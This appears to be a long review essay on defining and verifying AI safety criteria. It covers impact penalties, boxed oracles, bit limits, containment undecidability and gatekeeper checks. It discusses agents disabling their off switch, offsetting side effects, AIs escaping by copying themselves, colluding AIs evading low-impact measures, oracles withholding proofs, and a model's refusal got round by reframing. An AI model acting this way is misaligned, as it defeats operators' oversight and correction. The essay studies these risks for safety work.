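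In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) call plans like the last one offsetting. They used small simulated grid worlds to show that offsetting comes from the choice of baseline.

In one example, a conveyor belt is carrying a vase that will fall off the end and break. The agent earns 50 points for taking the vase off the belt, but it is penalized at every step for any difference from a baseline. If the baseline is the world in which the agent never acts, the vase breaks there, so the agent is penalized for as long as the vase stays intact. Once it has collected its points, it does best by putting the vase back on the belt. A medical system with this baseline could collect its reward for curing a patient and then avoid further penalties by letting the patient die.

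They compared three baselines:

| Baseline | A diner waits for sushi on a conveyor belt | The agent saves a vase |
|---|---|---|
| The world as it was at the start | The agent takes the dish away, because eating it can't be undone | The vase stays safe |
| The world if the agent had never acted | The agent leaves the dish alone | Most versions of the penalty make the agent put the vase back |
| The world if the agent had skipped only its latest action (the "stepwise" baseline) | The agent leaves the dish alone | The vase stays safe |

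The sushi result in the top row is for the two measures of change that Krakovna and colleagues favour. One is their own, relative reachability. Let *reach*(*x*, *y*) be how easily the agent can get the world from state *x* to state *y*. It equals 1 if the world is already in state *y*, falls by a constant factor *γ* for each step needed, and is 0 if the agent can never get there. With *s* for the actual state, *b* for the baseline state and *n* for the number of possible states *z*, the penalty is

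*d* = (1/*n*) Σ max(*reach*(*b*, *z*) − *reach*(*s*, *z*), 0)

This penalty is the average loss of options, so it is larger for breaking a hundred vases than for breaking one. A simpler penalty, based only on whether the agent can return to the baseline, is at its maximum in both cases.

The formula also shows why the agent puts the vase back. Suppose the only states are "safe" and "broken", the baseline is "broken", and the agent needs three steps to break a safe vase. With *γ* at 0.99, the penalty is (1 − 0.99³)/2, or about 0.015 per step. The agent can remove this small penalty by breaking the vase, which has no downside for it. If *γ* is 1, so that only permanent losses count, the penalty is zero and the agent leaves the vase where it is.

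The second measure is attainable utility preservation, which Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli introduced in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019). It replaces states with a set of *k* other goals that the agent might have had. Krakovna and colleagues write it as

*d* = (1/*k*) Σ |*V*(*b*) − *V*(*s*)|

where *V* is the highest score that the agent could reach on one of these goals from a given state. The vertical bars mean that gaining ability costs as much as losing it. An AI that took over the hospital's pharmacy would be better placed to achieve almost any goal, so it would pay a penalty even if nobody was hurt.

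Krakovna and colleagues gave an agent the chance to disable its own off switch. With a baseline in which the agent had never acted, penalties for losses alone didn't stop it from disabling the switch, but penalties for both losses and gains did. Unfortunately, the only version of relative reachability that saved the vase with this baseline penalizes only losses.

They recommend the stepwise baseline, which Turner and colleagues had also used. It penalizes the agent for each change only once, when the agent makes it, so undoing the change later doesn't reduce the penalty. To catch delayed effects, such as a vase breaking two steps after the agent puts it on a belt, the agent compares what would happen if it took the action and then did nothing with what would happen if it skipped the action and did nothing.

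That baseline has a drawback that Krakovna and colleagues don't raise. Like a population floor that officials reset for each generation, it absorbs every earlier change. Suppose that an oracle's farming advice earns it 0.2 points a year and each year permanently removes 1% of a region's remaining options, such as crops that will still grow there. Let the penalty be ten times the share of the original options lost:

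| After 100 years | Stepwise baseline | Never-acted baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Reward earned | 20 | 20 |
| Options lost | 63% | 63% |
| Total penalty | 6.3 | 372 |

With the stepwise baseline, the penalty is 0.1 in the first year and then shrinks, because 1% of what remains is less each year. The oracle therefore still scores higher by continuing. The never-acted baseline penalizes the whole accumulated loss again every year, so over a century of this advice the total penalty far exceeds the reward. A heavier weight on the stepwise penalty could also stop the oracle, but it would block a single useful change of the same size too.

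"Doing nothing" can be as poor a default for measuring impact as it is for measuring harm. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent driving along a winding road. If the agent did nothing at any given moment, the car would crash and the coffee would spill anyway, so the agent gets no penalty for spilling coffee over the seats. They suggest a better default, such as following the road, but don't know how to define one that suits every task.

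### From grids to larger worlds

These experiments isolate bad incentives clearly, but they provide little evidence about a real oracle. The agents used a perfect simulator to work out what would have happened if they had done nothing, and the exact version of relative reachability compares every pair of states, which is impossible outside a very small world.

*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) used a larger environment, SafeLife, a game in which patterns on a grid grow and die by fixed rules. An agent that preserved its ability to pursue a single randomly generated goal completed its tasks and disturbed fewer of the patterns. It is encouraging that one arbitrary goal was enough in a game, but in medicine such a goal might leave out something important, such as a patient's liver.

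More recently, *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) combines five goals in strict order of priority: deferring to people, keeping the off switch available, telling the truth, a version of attainable utility preservation, and finally the task. The impact penalty is needed for much less in this design, since other goals protect the off switch. But if a cure counted as a large impact, success at the task could not outweigh the penalty.

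### Does the measure need to know what people value?

Low impact was supposed to be simpler to define than avoiding bad impacts. Krakovna has since said that a low-impact definition probably can't be both useful and independent of human values. On the podcast AXRP (2021), she credited the point to Rohin Shah and mentioned Armstrong's example of a bucket of water, where judging the effect requires some knowledge of people's preferences. Her 2018 paper already suggests giving some states more weight than others and learning the weights from human feedback.

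Christiano, in a comment on the Arbital entry, proposed training a system to predict which changes people would call problematic, instead of writing a formula for impact. If the system could learn only what a "big change" is, and 1% of big changes matter, it could give each big change a 1% chance of mattering. It would then do at least as well as a system with a hand-written impact measure.

The entry's author replied that people have limited time to check what such a system flags. Ten checkers who each do 4 detailed and 40 quick checks a day can check 440 items. If the system ranks the catastrophe 1,000th, they will not reach it. The author also feared that a rule learned from examples would fail in some strange case as soon as the system had new options. Both concerns are reasonable, but a hand-written formula has the second problem too, as the vase and the farming advice show.

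### Making room for a cure

A hospital that uses an AI to find a cure for pancreatic cancer wants a large impact. The cure would lower the death rate, change hospitals' incomes and increase the population, and an impact penalty that works properly will discourage all of these effects. Exempting everything that follows from success would allow too much. In the Arbital entry's example, an AI has to paint all cars pink. People should be free to notice the colour, but an exemption that covers their surprise might also cover paint made of tiny self-copying machines.

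Armstrong and Levinstein consider lowering the weight *μ* until the AI does something useful, but they don't think this is safe. The operators might lower it a million times with no result, and the next step might make the AI dangerous without it ever having been useful and safe. There may be no safe setting, since even the news that the AI had done something could affect economic policy and the future of AI research.

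They therefore make deliberate exceptions. The simplest exempts the AI's message, *O*. A second machine prints random text whenever the AI is off, so that any message has some chance of appearing without the AI, and the penalty becomes

*R* = max |P(*V* given on and *O*) − P(*V* given off and *O*)|

The AI is penalized only for effects that the message itself doesn't explain, like those of a radio signal or a copy of its code on another computer. Armstrong and Levinstein say that this doesn't make the message safe. The hospital's oracle isn't penalized for the compound that ruins the liver, because the same doctors would have given the same drug to the same patients if the random machine had happened to print the same four pages. The exception gives up control over the only output the hospital uses, so the penalty that remains only defines what it means for the AI to stay in the box.

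A more careful version exempts a result instead of a message. Armstrong and Levinstein imagine asking the AI for stock market advice. If their fortune has grown tenfold a year later, they announce that the advice was good. The AI must then keep the world close to one in which a random tip turned out equally well. They call the AI a "probability pump" because it raises the probability of something that might have happened anyway.

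The hospital could use this with its list of 1,024 compounds. If the AI is off, a random number picks the compound. The exempt result is an announcement that the trial shrank tumours. Suppose that one in twenty of the compounds that pass the trial later destroys the liver:

| What the oracle picks | Chance of liver damage after a successful trial | Difference from a lucky random pick |
|---|---|---|
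| A compound it knows to be toxic | 100% | 95 percentage points |
| A compound it knows to be harmless | 0% | 5 percentage points |
| A compound whose toxicity it can't predict | 5% | 0 |

This protects against the toxic choice by giving it a much larger penalty than the harmless one, but only if the oracle knows about the toxicity and someone has included liver disease among the variables. If every compound that shrank tumours also damaged the liver, the damage would be part of the baseline and add no penalty.

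This exception suits choosing from a list better than inventing a drug. Armstrong and Levinstein want success without the AI to be reasonably likely, since otherwise the comparison is with a very strange world. They accept a chance of one in 1,000. A random machine would almost never print a molecule that nobody had thought of and that also cured cancer.

The last exception uses two AIs, Alice and Bob, to aim a laser at an asteroid heading for Earth. Alice works out the horizontal coordinate and Bob the vertical one, and each considers only worlds in which the other is off. In those worlds the laser misses, so giving a correct coordinate has little impact. Both therefore give the correct coordinate, and the laser saves the planet. The method fails if the AIs can move around and see each other, because each would then have to assume the other is off while seeing that it is on.

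The trick relies on neither AI counting what the two do jointly. The Arbital entry describes this gap in the measure as a danger, because two AIs that would each take over if the other failed could both count their own impact as almost nothing, on the grounds that the other would have taken over anyway. To address the more general risk that the effects of many low-impact AIs add up, Armstrong and Levinstein propose making each AI indifferent to the others, but they call this a patch and not a proof that nothing else can go wrong.

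Vanessa Kosoy raised a different objection to the laser in a comment on Armstrong's 2017 post *Paper on reduced impact ideas*. If people have a full mathematical model of the laser and the asteroid, they can give the problem to a safe oracle that only does mathematics. If the AI has to work out the physics for itself, the coordinate it considers correct might achieve its goal through an unintended influence on the world. Nobody has a full mathematical model of pancreatic cancer, so the hospital would face the same risk.

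## What must a useful criterion rule out, and what must it still allow?

An oracle that prints a blank page meets nearly every proposed definition of safety. Arbital's *Safe but useless* offers a rock as the ideal model of an agent with maximal safety and minimal usefulness. The rock is trivially safe because it meets the criterion only by doing nothing useful.

The entry compares the problem to making scissors safe. Someone who tries hard enough can still get hurt with scissors just sharp enough to cut paper. Wrapping the blades in foam rubber makes them harmless, but then they can't cut paper. They might still cut clay, but that doesn't justify the design unless someone can name a very useful purpose for cutting clay.

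Computer scientists have the same problem when they check programs. They call "nothing bad ever happens" a safety property and "something good eventually happens" a liveness property. The programming newsletter Computer Things points out that a system that does nothing satisfies every safety property. Designers of library software therefore need both kinds. The program must never lend one copy to two people at once, and anyone who requests a book must eventually get a chance to borrow it.

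### The theorem-checking oracle

Arbital's example of an oracle with very limited uses is one that reports whether a theorem follows from the Zermelo-Fraenkel axioms, the usual starting point for modern mathematics. Like the filter in Christiano's scheme, it outputs a single bit indicating whether a proof is valid, so people could trust a "yes".

Yudkowsky, in *Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle*, reaches this design through a dialogue in which Alice keeps adding restrictions to an oracle and Bob keeps finding ways round them. She finally proposes a proof checker that outputs 0 or 1 and is then destroyed by thermite. Bob agrees that this might work, but asks how it would save the world. Alice expects it to advance mathematics further than people could in two hundred years. Bob answers that it would put his own field, the theory of safe AI, perhaps a month ahead, because most of the work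 there is thinking up theorems. If the oracle could also suggest theorems, it would again have a rich output channel.

Anyone who calls a system useless needs to say what they want it for. Bob judges the box by whether it can prevent a global catastrophe, but by a mathematician's standard it would be one of the most useful machines ever built.

The LessWrong post *pivotal acts using an unaligned agi* replies that people could get whole designs out of such a box by asking many yes-or-no questions. Christiano's genies could distort the result of a similar procedure by withholding short proofs. The post's remedy is an interactive proof, in which the checker asks the AI randomly chosen questions and can confirm a "no" as well as a "yes". The AI has to prove that no shorter design exists before anyone moves on to longer ones. Only the first design in a fixed order is acceptable, so the AI cannot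 choose among designs.

The AI can still refuse to answer, and so steer people towards other questions. The post calls this a potentially fatal obstacle. The question also has to be mathematical, and nobody has a mathematical definition of a cured patient. The method would suit tasks like finding flaws in software or cracking codes, but an answer to these can be dangerous even when it is fixed in advance. A burglar can use a flaw in the hospital's computers even if the oracle had no choice about which flaw to report.

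### Saying what failure would be

A criterion also has to describe how a system could fail it. *Systems that cannot be unsafe cannot be safe* (Manheim, 2023) argues that people who call an AI model safe often haven't said what would make it unsafe. Engineers rate a metal rod for a certain load, time and range of temperatures, then test whether it stays within limits. Developers who probe a language model for known faults have no such standard. Manheim concludes that a released model is unsafe unless its developer has said what people can safely use it for and checked it against a relevant standard.

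Several readers accepted the worry but rejected that conclusion. One pointed out that a rod makes a car equally safe whether or not anyone has written a standard for rods, although using a rod without a standard would be foolish. Another observed that people can sensibly discuss when a grizzly bear is safe without an explicit standard for bears. A third argued that, even without a standard, testers who try and fail to make GPT-4 do dangerous things have evidence that this is hard to do.

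Manheim replied that he was writing about what people claim to know. He suggested a clumsier title, to the effect that nobody can claim a system is safe in some respect without some idea of what it would mean for it to be unsafe in that respect. He wrote that if someone calls a thing "qwrgz", he can only ask what they mean.

This narrower claim seems right, but the objections still matter. A machine can be dangerous before anyone has defined danger, so to judge a standard, people first need some informal sense of which systems should fail it, as one commenter noted. Another said that there are no unsafe models, only unsafe applications of them, which supports judging the hospital's procedures along with its machine.

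Manheim's condition doesn't rule out the rock, because the hospital can write down exactly what a dangerous answer would be, and a rock will never give one.

### Five requirements

The failures of the definitions suggest five requirements for a useful criterion. The literature directly supports three. The other two, about dividing harm and reclassifying victims, are inferred from examples that writers used for other purposes.

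| A useful criterion must | The failure behind it | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Judge what the system would do, as well as what it has done | An oracle gives forty good answers and then a lethal one | Khlaaf's work on hazards |
| Give the same verdict however the same harm is divided over time or among systems | 900,000 deaths a year pass a limit of one million | Reconstruction |
| Give the same verdict whatever class the victims are put in | Everyone becomes another species, and no "humans" have died | Reconstruction |
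| Count what readers do with the answers | Only text leaves the box, and patients die of the recipe | Armstrong and O'Rourke, among others |
| Pass at least one useful system | Only the blank page passes | Arbital and Yudkowsky |

In *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, Franco and Gershenson (2026) compare several forward-looking definitions of safety for AI agents (language models connected to tools). The simplest limits the share of an agent's requests that are dangerous. They reject it because an agent could be certain to make a dangerous request eventually and still count as almost perfectly safe, as long as it had a vast number of harmless requests. By this measure, an oracle that prints 9,999 good recipes and one lethal one is 99.99% safe.

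They prefer to ask how likely a typical user's input is to lead to a dangerous request within a set number of steps. This works for ordinary users but fails against a malicious one who searches for the right input. For that case, they suggest measuring how hard it is to construct a dangerous input.

The requirement about divided harm can be put in symbols. Let *h*ᵢₜ be the harm that system *i* causes in year *t*. A criterion that depends only on the total

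*H* = Σᵢ Σₜ *h*ᵢₜ

gives the same verdict however the harm is split, whereas separate limits on each *h*ᵢₜ can miss a large total.

One objection is that spreading harm out can make it less serious. A country might cope with a million deaths over a decade but not in a week. But if its hospitals collapsed, *H* would include the additional deaths. Another objection is that the hospital's oracle could fail because of machines that the hospital doesn't control. That is uncomfortable, but a factory beside an already polluted river is in the same position.

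Franco and Gershenson show how the choice of victims can be abused. Alice may call a program safe if it damages Bob but not her. Alice and Bob may both call it safe because neither notices that it harms Eve. Franco and Gershenson conclude that danger is partly subjective and leave the matter to ethics. A criterion can meet the requirement about victims without settling every such question. Its writers have to name the features that qualify something for protection, such as the ability to suffer, and apply them regardless of what anyone calls the victim.

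A criterion can meet the requirement to pass useful systems by passing every system. *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (Bajaj, Singh and colleagues, 2026) shows a similar weakness in a test of fairness. Four copies of a small language model voted on invented loan applications, and an AI judge combined the votes. This committee approved about 98% of applicants, including 95% of those with poor credit. Its approval rates for different groups were therefore nearly equal, as the fairness test required, but a lender could no longer learn anything about risk from its decisions.

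### Why safe parts need not make a safe whole

Testing each system separately, even perfectly, can miss a danger that appears when people use the systems together. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) proves this with three capabilities. In its model, a system starts with some capabilities, and rules specify which capabilities together produce another. The closure of a set of capabilities, written cl, is every capability the system can reach by applying the rules until nothing new appears. A system is safe if its closure contains no forbidden capability.

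Suppose that *u*₁ is knowing the structure of a poison, *u*₂ is knowing how to make molecules of that type, and the forbidden capability *f* is having the poison. The only rule is that *u*₁ and *u*₂ together produce *f*. Then

- cl({*u*₁}) = {*u*₁}
- cl({*u*₂}) = {*u*₂}
- cl({*u*₁, *u*₂}) = {*u*₁, *u*₂, *f*}

An oracle that supplies only a poison's structure is safe, and so is one that supplies only the method for making it, but a chemist who reads both answers can make the poison.

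A shared limit on total harm doesn't solve this problem if inspectors measure each oracle alone, because each one's measured harm is zero, and so is the total. They have to estimate the harm from using both oracles together. Under Spera's rule, which applies to groups of any size, inspectors list the smallest combinations of capabilities that lead to something forbidden, then check whether the group's pooled capabilities include one of them. In this example the list has one entry, but with many capabilities it can become very long.

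Spera says security specialists have long known that attackers can combine permissions that are harmless separately. The failure requires a rule by which two or more capabilities together produce another. If each capability could arise only from a single other one, two systems together could reach only what one or the other could already reach alone.

To find out how common such rules are, Spera examined 900 multi-step tasks from two public collections and found at least one joint dependency in 42.6% of them. These were ordinary tasks for AI tools, so the figure doesn't show how often the combinations are dangerous. The figure also depends partly on an automatic labelling rule, and Spera had not yet finished a planned check on other collections. He has a provisional patent on the method, which gives him a commercial interest in it.

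The model also leaves out protective capabilities. Spera proves that every subset of a safe set is safe, so in the model, removing a capability from a safe set can never make it unsafe. But if the hospital closed the laboratory that tests for liver damage, the same oracle would become more dangerous.

Bajaj and colleagues found a related effect in an experiment with their loan committee. Four agents, acting as regulator, data scientist, risk manager and consumer advocate, judged each application in turn, and each saw the earlier opinions. When the researchers changed only the order of the agents, a small model's approval rate ranged from 67% to above 95%. The paper elsewhere reports a spread of 59 percentage points for small models, so the exact size of the effect is unclear, but even the smaller spread is large.

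Larger models agreed with each other over 99.9% of the time and corrected almost none of the earlier mistakes. A hospital might try to catch a bad recipe by passing it through four oracles in turn. If the oracles behaved like these agents, the last three would mostly repeat the first one's answer. Asking all four separately would remove the effect of order, but in the loan experiment, the committee whose members were asked separately approved nearly everyone.

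### When anyone can read the answer

A useful oracle may struggle to pass a criterion that counts what readers do with its answers if some readers mean harm. Mattsson, Berker and colleagues (2026) begin *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* with an everyday example. They asked Claude Opus 5.5, a model made by Anthropic, for ways to make a coworker unhappy, and it refused. Then they wrote that they suspected a coworker of trying to upset them, and asked which tactics to expect. The model listed tactics that a bully could use equally well.

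They study whether an AI could avoid this by finding advice that helps only the well-meaning reader. In their model, a defender and an attacker play a game in which one side's gain is the other's loss. Both know the payoff of every combination of moves, but neither can necessarily work out the best strategy. A more powerful AI publishes advice. They prove that the following three conditions can't all hold:

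- In every game, the AI tells the defender enough to compute her best strategy.
- In at least one game, it does not tell the attacker enough to compute his.
- Both sides see the same advice and everything they need to interpret it.

The proof assumes that the attacker can solve any problem the defender can, and can also solve systems of linear equations. The attacker uses the advice to work out the defender's best strategy, then derives his own from it.

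A small invented example shows how. A guard can watch one of two drug stores each night. If store A is unguarded, a thief can take three boxes from it, and from an unguarded store B he can take one. The AI advises guarding A on three nights out of four. From this the thief learns that both stores belong in his plan. He then looks for the probability *q* of raiding A at which the guard would lose equally much by watching either store:

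1 − *q* = 3*q*

The left side is the expected loss if she watches A, and the right side is the loss if she watches B. So he should raid A one night in four. Anyone could solve this game without advice, but in a game with thousands of options, the hard part is finding out which ones matter, and advice to the defender reveals that.

The theorem measures harm by what the attacker can calculate, not what he can do. If the guard follows the advice, she loses 0.75 of a box a night on average, whichever store the thief raids. In any game of this kind, a defender who plays her best strategy is guaranteed a minimum result, whatever the attacker learns. The advice stops the thief from making mistakes that would have helped the guard. A guard who hasn't read the advice isn't guaranteed that minimum.

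The requirement to help the defender is also strict, because the AI must help her fully in every game. The theorem doesn't show that partially helping her must help the attacker equally. Mattsson and colleagues note that an AI can meet the other two conditions by doing nothing, provided the attacker can't find his best strategy without help. That assumption depends on a widely believed but unproved conjecture about which calculations are hard.

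The result is more hopeful when the players lack facts instead of computing power. Suppose the world is in one of four equally likely states, A, B, C or D. A defender who knows the state always wins in A and B, and an attacker who knows it always wins in C and D.

| What the AI announces | Defender's chance of winning |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1/2 |
| The true state, whatever it is | 1/2 |
| The state if it is A or B, and nothing if it is C or D | 3/4 |

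With the selective policy, the defender wins every time in A and B and half the time in C and D. The AI needs to know which facts favor the defender, but not who is reading. For example, a public oracle could print the antidote to a poison and leave out how to make the poison. The best policy is not always this obvious, and computing it can be intractable even for a restricted class of security games.

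An AI can also reveal information by staying silent. In another of their examples, the players' interests are not completely opposed, and the attacker doesn't know whether the defender is strong or weak. Without an AI, he makes a minor attack, which leaves her with a payoff of 2 whether she is strong or weak. An AI that can vouch publicly for strong defenders will do so, because the attacker then stays away and a strong defender gets 3. But he will conclude that any defender it doesn't vouch for is weak and launch a major attack, which leaves her with −10. If both types are equally common, the defenders' average payoff falls from 2 to −3.5. Defenders would do better on average if the AI could commit in advance to saying nothing.

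Neither confinement nor good intentions is enough to make an oracle safe if anyone can read its answers. Mattsson and colleagues suggest restricting access to the advice by vetting users or asking follow-up questions that a genuine defender could answer more easily than an attacker. They admit that an attacker might invent experiences or behave well for several rounds if the advice was valuable enough. They also consider making advice deliberately imprecise, but expect market pressure against it.

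The hospital has an advantage here because it decides who enters the room. Its criterion could count the list of permitted readers as part of how the system is used, so the same four pages might be safe in the laboratory but unsafe on a public website. The theorem is also about contests, and most of medicine isn't a contest. For example, a drug that shrinks tumours can help a patient without helping an attacker.

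### The five families against six cases

The comparison below uses one simple version of each family of definitions. "No harm" means no human is worse off than they would be without the system. The limit on deaths is one million excess deaths a year. The limit on bits is ten per answer, with no other leaks. "No reason to act outside" means the system's score doesn't depend on anything its answers cause outside the box. "Low impact" means the world stays close to how it would have been if the system had never run, and the effects of its answers count as impact.

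The six cases are:

- an inert machine, which prints nothing
- a slow killer, which answers "yes" when farmers ask whether to use a pesticide that kills 900,000 people a year
- a suppressor of births, which prints a gene sequence of 1,000 letters that makes everyone sterile and kills nobody
- an escape, in which a system copies itself to somebody else's computer and injures no one
- a simulator, which creates ten thousand suffering minds to predict a drug's side effects and then prints "yes"
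- a real cure, a newly invented drug for pancreatic cancer that saves 400 patients for each one it kills

Most people would want a definition to accept the cure and reject every other case except the inert machine, which it may accept as long as that isn't the only case it accepts. The inert machine is a version of Arbital's rock. The verdicts on the other cases are reconstructions.

| Case | No harm | Limit on deaths | Limit on bits | No reason to act outside | Low impact |
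|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inert machine | Safe | Safe | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| Slow killer | Unsafe | Safe | Safe | Depends on motive | Disputed |
| Suppressor of births | Disputed | Safe | Unsafe | Depends on motive | Unsafe |
| Escape | Disputed | Disputed | Unsafe | Depends on motive | Disputed |
| Suffering minds in the box | Disputed | Safe | Safe | Depends on motive | Safe |
| Real cure | Unsafe | Safe | Unsafe | Depends on motive | Disputed |

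The limit on bits rules out the gene sequence and the cure because both are too long. The sequence takes 2,000 bits at two bits per letter, and the cure, a new molecule, takes about 200 bits to name. The limit allows the pesticide because the answer "yes" takes only one bit.

Under a definition based on reasons, whether a system is safe depends on its motive, not on the result. An oracle passes if it recommends the pesticide because it misunderstands the chemistry, but fails if it does so to reduce the population. An oracle that prints the cure because it wants the patients to live also fails, since its score depends on what happens to them outside. It would pass if it printed the same page only for a score awarded inside the room. A system can even escape without any interest in the outside world, if it mistakes a real network for part of a test.

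The birth suppressor breaks the rule against harm if people did not agree to become sterile. If everyone knew what the sequence did and chose to use it, it is hard to name anyone who is worse off.

In the escape, nobody has been hurt, so on its record so far the system meets both the rule against harm and the limit on deaths. A criterion that looks ahead has to include what the copy might do next, so its result depends on someone's estimate of that risk. Low-impact measures also differ here. A few files on an idle computer hardly change the world, but a measure based on what the system is able to do, such as attainable utility preservation, could show a large increase.

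The rule against harm excludes the simulator only if the simulated patients can suffer and count as human. The limit on deaths allows it even then, because deleting ten thousand minds would cause far fewer than a million deaths.

Whether a low-impact definition permits the slow-killing pesticide or the cure depends on how large a change it allows. The pesticide adds 900,000 deaths a year. Pancreatic cancer kills very roughly half a million people a year worldwide, so a cure that reached everyone would prevent a comparable number of deaths. A measure that ignores whether deaths rise or fall could accept the cure and reject the pesticide only if its limit fell between the two changes. No limit could accept a cure for heart disease and still reject the pesticide, because heart disease kills many more people than the pesticide does.

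## Can anyone establish that a system meets the criterion?

The six cases included a description of what each system does, but a hospital with a real oracle has only the program. Someone has to work out what the program would do before anyone relies on it. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021) argue in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* that this is impossible in principle for a superintelligent system.

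### The harming problem

Alfonseca and colleagues imagine a checker called Harm. Given a program *R* and an input *D*, it must return "true" if running *R* on *D* would harm humans and "false" if not. It must always finish and be right for every program and input. They call this the harming problem.

The proof that nobody can write Harm relies on Alan Turing's 1936 result that no program can tell, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop ("halt") or run forever. If someone had such a predictor, they could write a program that runs the predictor on its own code and then does the opposite of what was predicted, so the predictor would be wrong about that program.

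The proof turns Harm into a predictor of this kind:

1. Take any program *T* and any input *I*.
2. Write a new program, HaltHarm, that runs *T* on *I* and, if that ever finishes, carries out an operation called HarmHumans.
3. Running *T* on *I* is only a calculation inside the machine, so it harms nobody. HaltHarm therefore harms people if *T* halts on *I*, and otherwise never does.
4. Give HaltHarm to Harm. The answer "true" means that *T* halts, and "false" means that it runs forever.
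5. This would work for every *T* and *I*, so Harm would solve the halting problem. Turing proved that no program can, so Harm can't exist.

Even a short, ordinary program can cause this problem. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) gives an example that is easy to adapt to an oracle. The program goes through the even numbers from 4 upwards, checks whether each is the sum of two primes, and prints a lethal recipe if it finds one that isn't. Goldbach's conjecture is that no such number exists. Nobody has proved it, and computers have found no exception below 4 × 10¹⁸. To certify that the program is harmless, someone would have to prove the conjecture.

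The proof assumes that harm is already defined. HarmHumans is a single explicit instruction, and the checker only has to determine whether the machine ever reaches it. The hospital's oracle has no such instruction, because it only prints text that other people act on. Even with a perfect definition of harm, which it lacks, the hospital would therefore still face the harming problem.

### What "non-trivial" means in Rice's theorem

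In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice proved a much more general result. No program can decide, for every program, whether it has a given non-trivial property, as long as the property concerns what programs compute and not how they are written. "Non-trivial" here means only that some programs have the property and some don't; it is not the opposite of "trivially safe". If every program meets a criterion, or none does, a checker can give the same verdict each time without examining the program.

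A criterion that passes a useful system and rejects a dangerous one is non-trivial in the sense of Rice's theorem. If it also depends only on a program's behaviour, no algorithm can decide for every program whether the program meets it, however well the criterion defines harm.

The theorem doesn't cover facts that an inspector can read off the design, such as the length of a program. This makes it easier to show that a system meets the definition that limits how many bits leave the box. The ten-bit printer enforces the limit whatever the oracle calculates, so nobody has to predict the oracle's behaviour. However, confirming the limit doesn't establish that the bits that leave are harmless.

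### Deciding every program and proving one

*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, makes the main objection, which is that Turing and Rice ruled out a single method that works for every program, but not a proof about one particular program. Similarly, no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, yet Pythagoras' theorem has a proof. A program that prints "I am not dangerous" and stops is entirely predictable. Even *On Controllability of AI* (2020), a survey that is pessimistic about boxing, notes that the impossibility proof applies only to arbitrary programs.

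Evidence for this distinction now comes from an example that Alfonseca and colleagues used to show how hard prediction can be. The example was busy beavers, the machines of a given size that do the most before stopping. At the time, mathematicians had exact answers only for machines with fewer than five internal states, and for about 40 five-state machines, every attempt to prove that they run forever had failed. Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues (2025) settled the five-state case in *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value*. They listed 181,385,789 machines, proved whether each one halts, and verified the result with proof-checking software. The longest run that ends takes 47,176,870 steps.

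Researchers settled the five-state machines without a method that works for machines of every size, which still does not exist. The result is less encouraging about the effort required, because it came more than 40 years after the previous busy beaver value, and a five-state machine is far simpler than any useful AI system.

To get from a claim about all programs to a claim about one program, Alfonseca and colleagues add the assumption that a superintelligent machine must be able to run any program, with the state of the world as its input. Predicting the machine would then mean predicting arbitrary programs. CSER replies that engineers could build an AI that doesn't run arbitrary subroutines, and that solving real problems doesn't require it to.

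The assumption also proves less than it seems to. Suppose the machine in the box can run any program but its printer is unplugged. We can be sure it won't print a recipe even though we can't predict everything it will calculate. That machine is trivially safe, but the ten-bit printer also limits the output regardless of what the machine calculates, and it is sometimes useful.

CSER's advice is harder to follow with AI agents that routinely write and run programs. Developers could forbid this, but the agents would be much less useful. If they allow it, somebody has to judge a stream of new programs written by a system that may be trying to get an unsafe one approved.

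### What a gatekeeper can confirm

Pérez-Acle studies this situation. A gatekeeper reads each program and decides whether it may run, and every verdict needs evidence that a machine can check in a finite time. The table shows what the gatekeeper could establish with unlimited patience:

| Requirement | Can it confirm every violation? | Can it confirm every case of compliance? |
|---|---|---|
| The program never performs a forbidden act | Yes | No |
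| Its published output is the same whichever of two secrets it holds | No | No |
| It eventually answers every request | No | No |
| Any of these, judged only on a fixed number of steps | Yes | Yes |

Watching a program long enough will reveal any forbidden act it commits, but a program that has committed none so far may still do so at the next step. The requirement about secrets, which is related to Goguen and Meseguer's noninterference, is harder both to confirm and to refute. If two runs have different secrets and only one has published a word, the program may be leaking the secret, or the other run may be slow. The requirement to answer every request, which rules out the inert machine, is no easier to check, because a program may ignore a request after answering a thousand others, or may still answer one that is pending.

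A time limit makes all three requirements decidable, because the gatekeeper can run the program in a sealed sandbox until time runs out. Pérez-Acle proves that a checker that is never wrong must run for roughly the whole time limit on some programs. For any checker that always finishes early, someone can write a program that runs the checker on its own code and then, before the deadline, does the opposite of what the checker predicts.

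Programs like these are rare unless somebody writes them on purpose. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs, of which 1.6% were unsafe. A test that ran each program for eight steps missed 30.2% of the unsafe ones among the longest programs, but a 128-step test missed none. Faster checkers failed every time against programs written to defeat them. These results give little reassurance about confining an AI, because confinement is meant for systems with a motive to fool their testers.

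A gatekeeper that admits only programs with a valid proof that they meet the criterion will never admit a bad one, although it will turn away infinitely many good ones. Alfonseca and colleagues conclude that, at best, people will have to accept some small rate of error in judging which machines are harmful, but this doesn't follow if the checker may decline to answer. In Pérez-Acle's terms, the gatekeeper needs a checkable list that contains everything it must admit and nothing it must refuse, and it can ignore where the remaining programs belong.

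For the hospital, the obligation might be to admit programs that rank compounds from a fixed list. Such a program can be simple enough to check completely. But the forbidden act in Pérez-Acle's theorems is a specified event inside the computer, and he says it is "not a model of harm".

### Building from proven parts

Developers could build systems whose design guarantees the property they want, instead of checking finished programs for it. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) accepts Rice's theorem and proposes starting with a few components and operations that provably have the property. If every permitted way of combining them preserves the property, then every system built from them has it too, and infinitely many such systems can be built.

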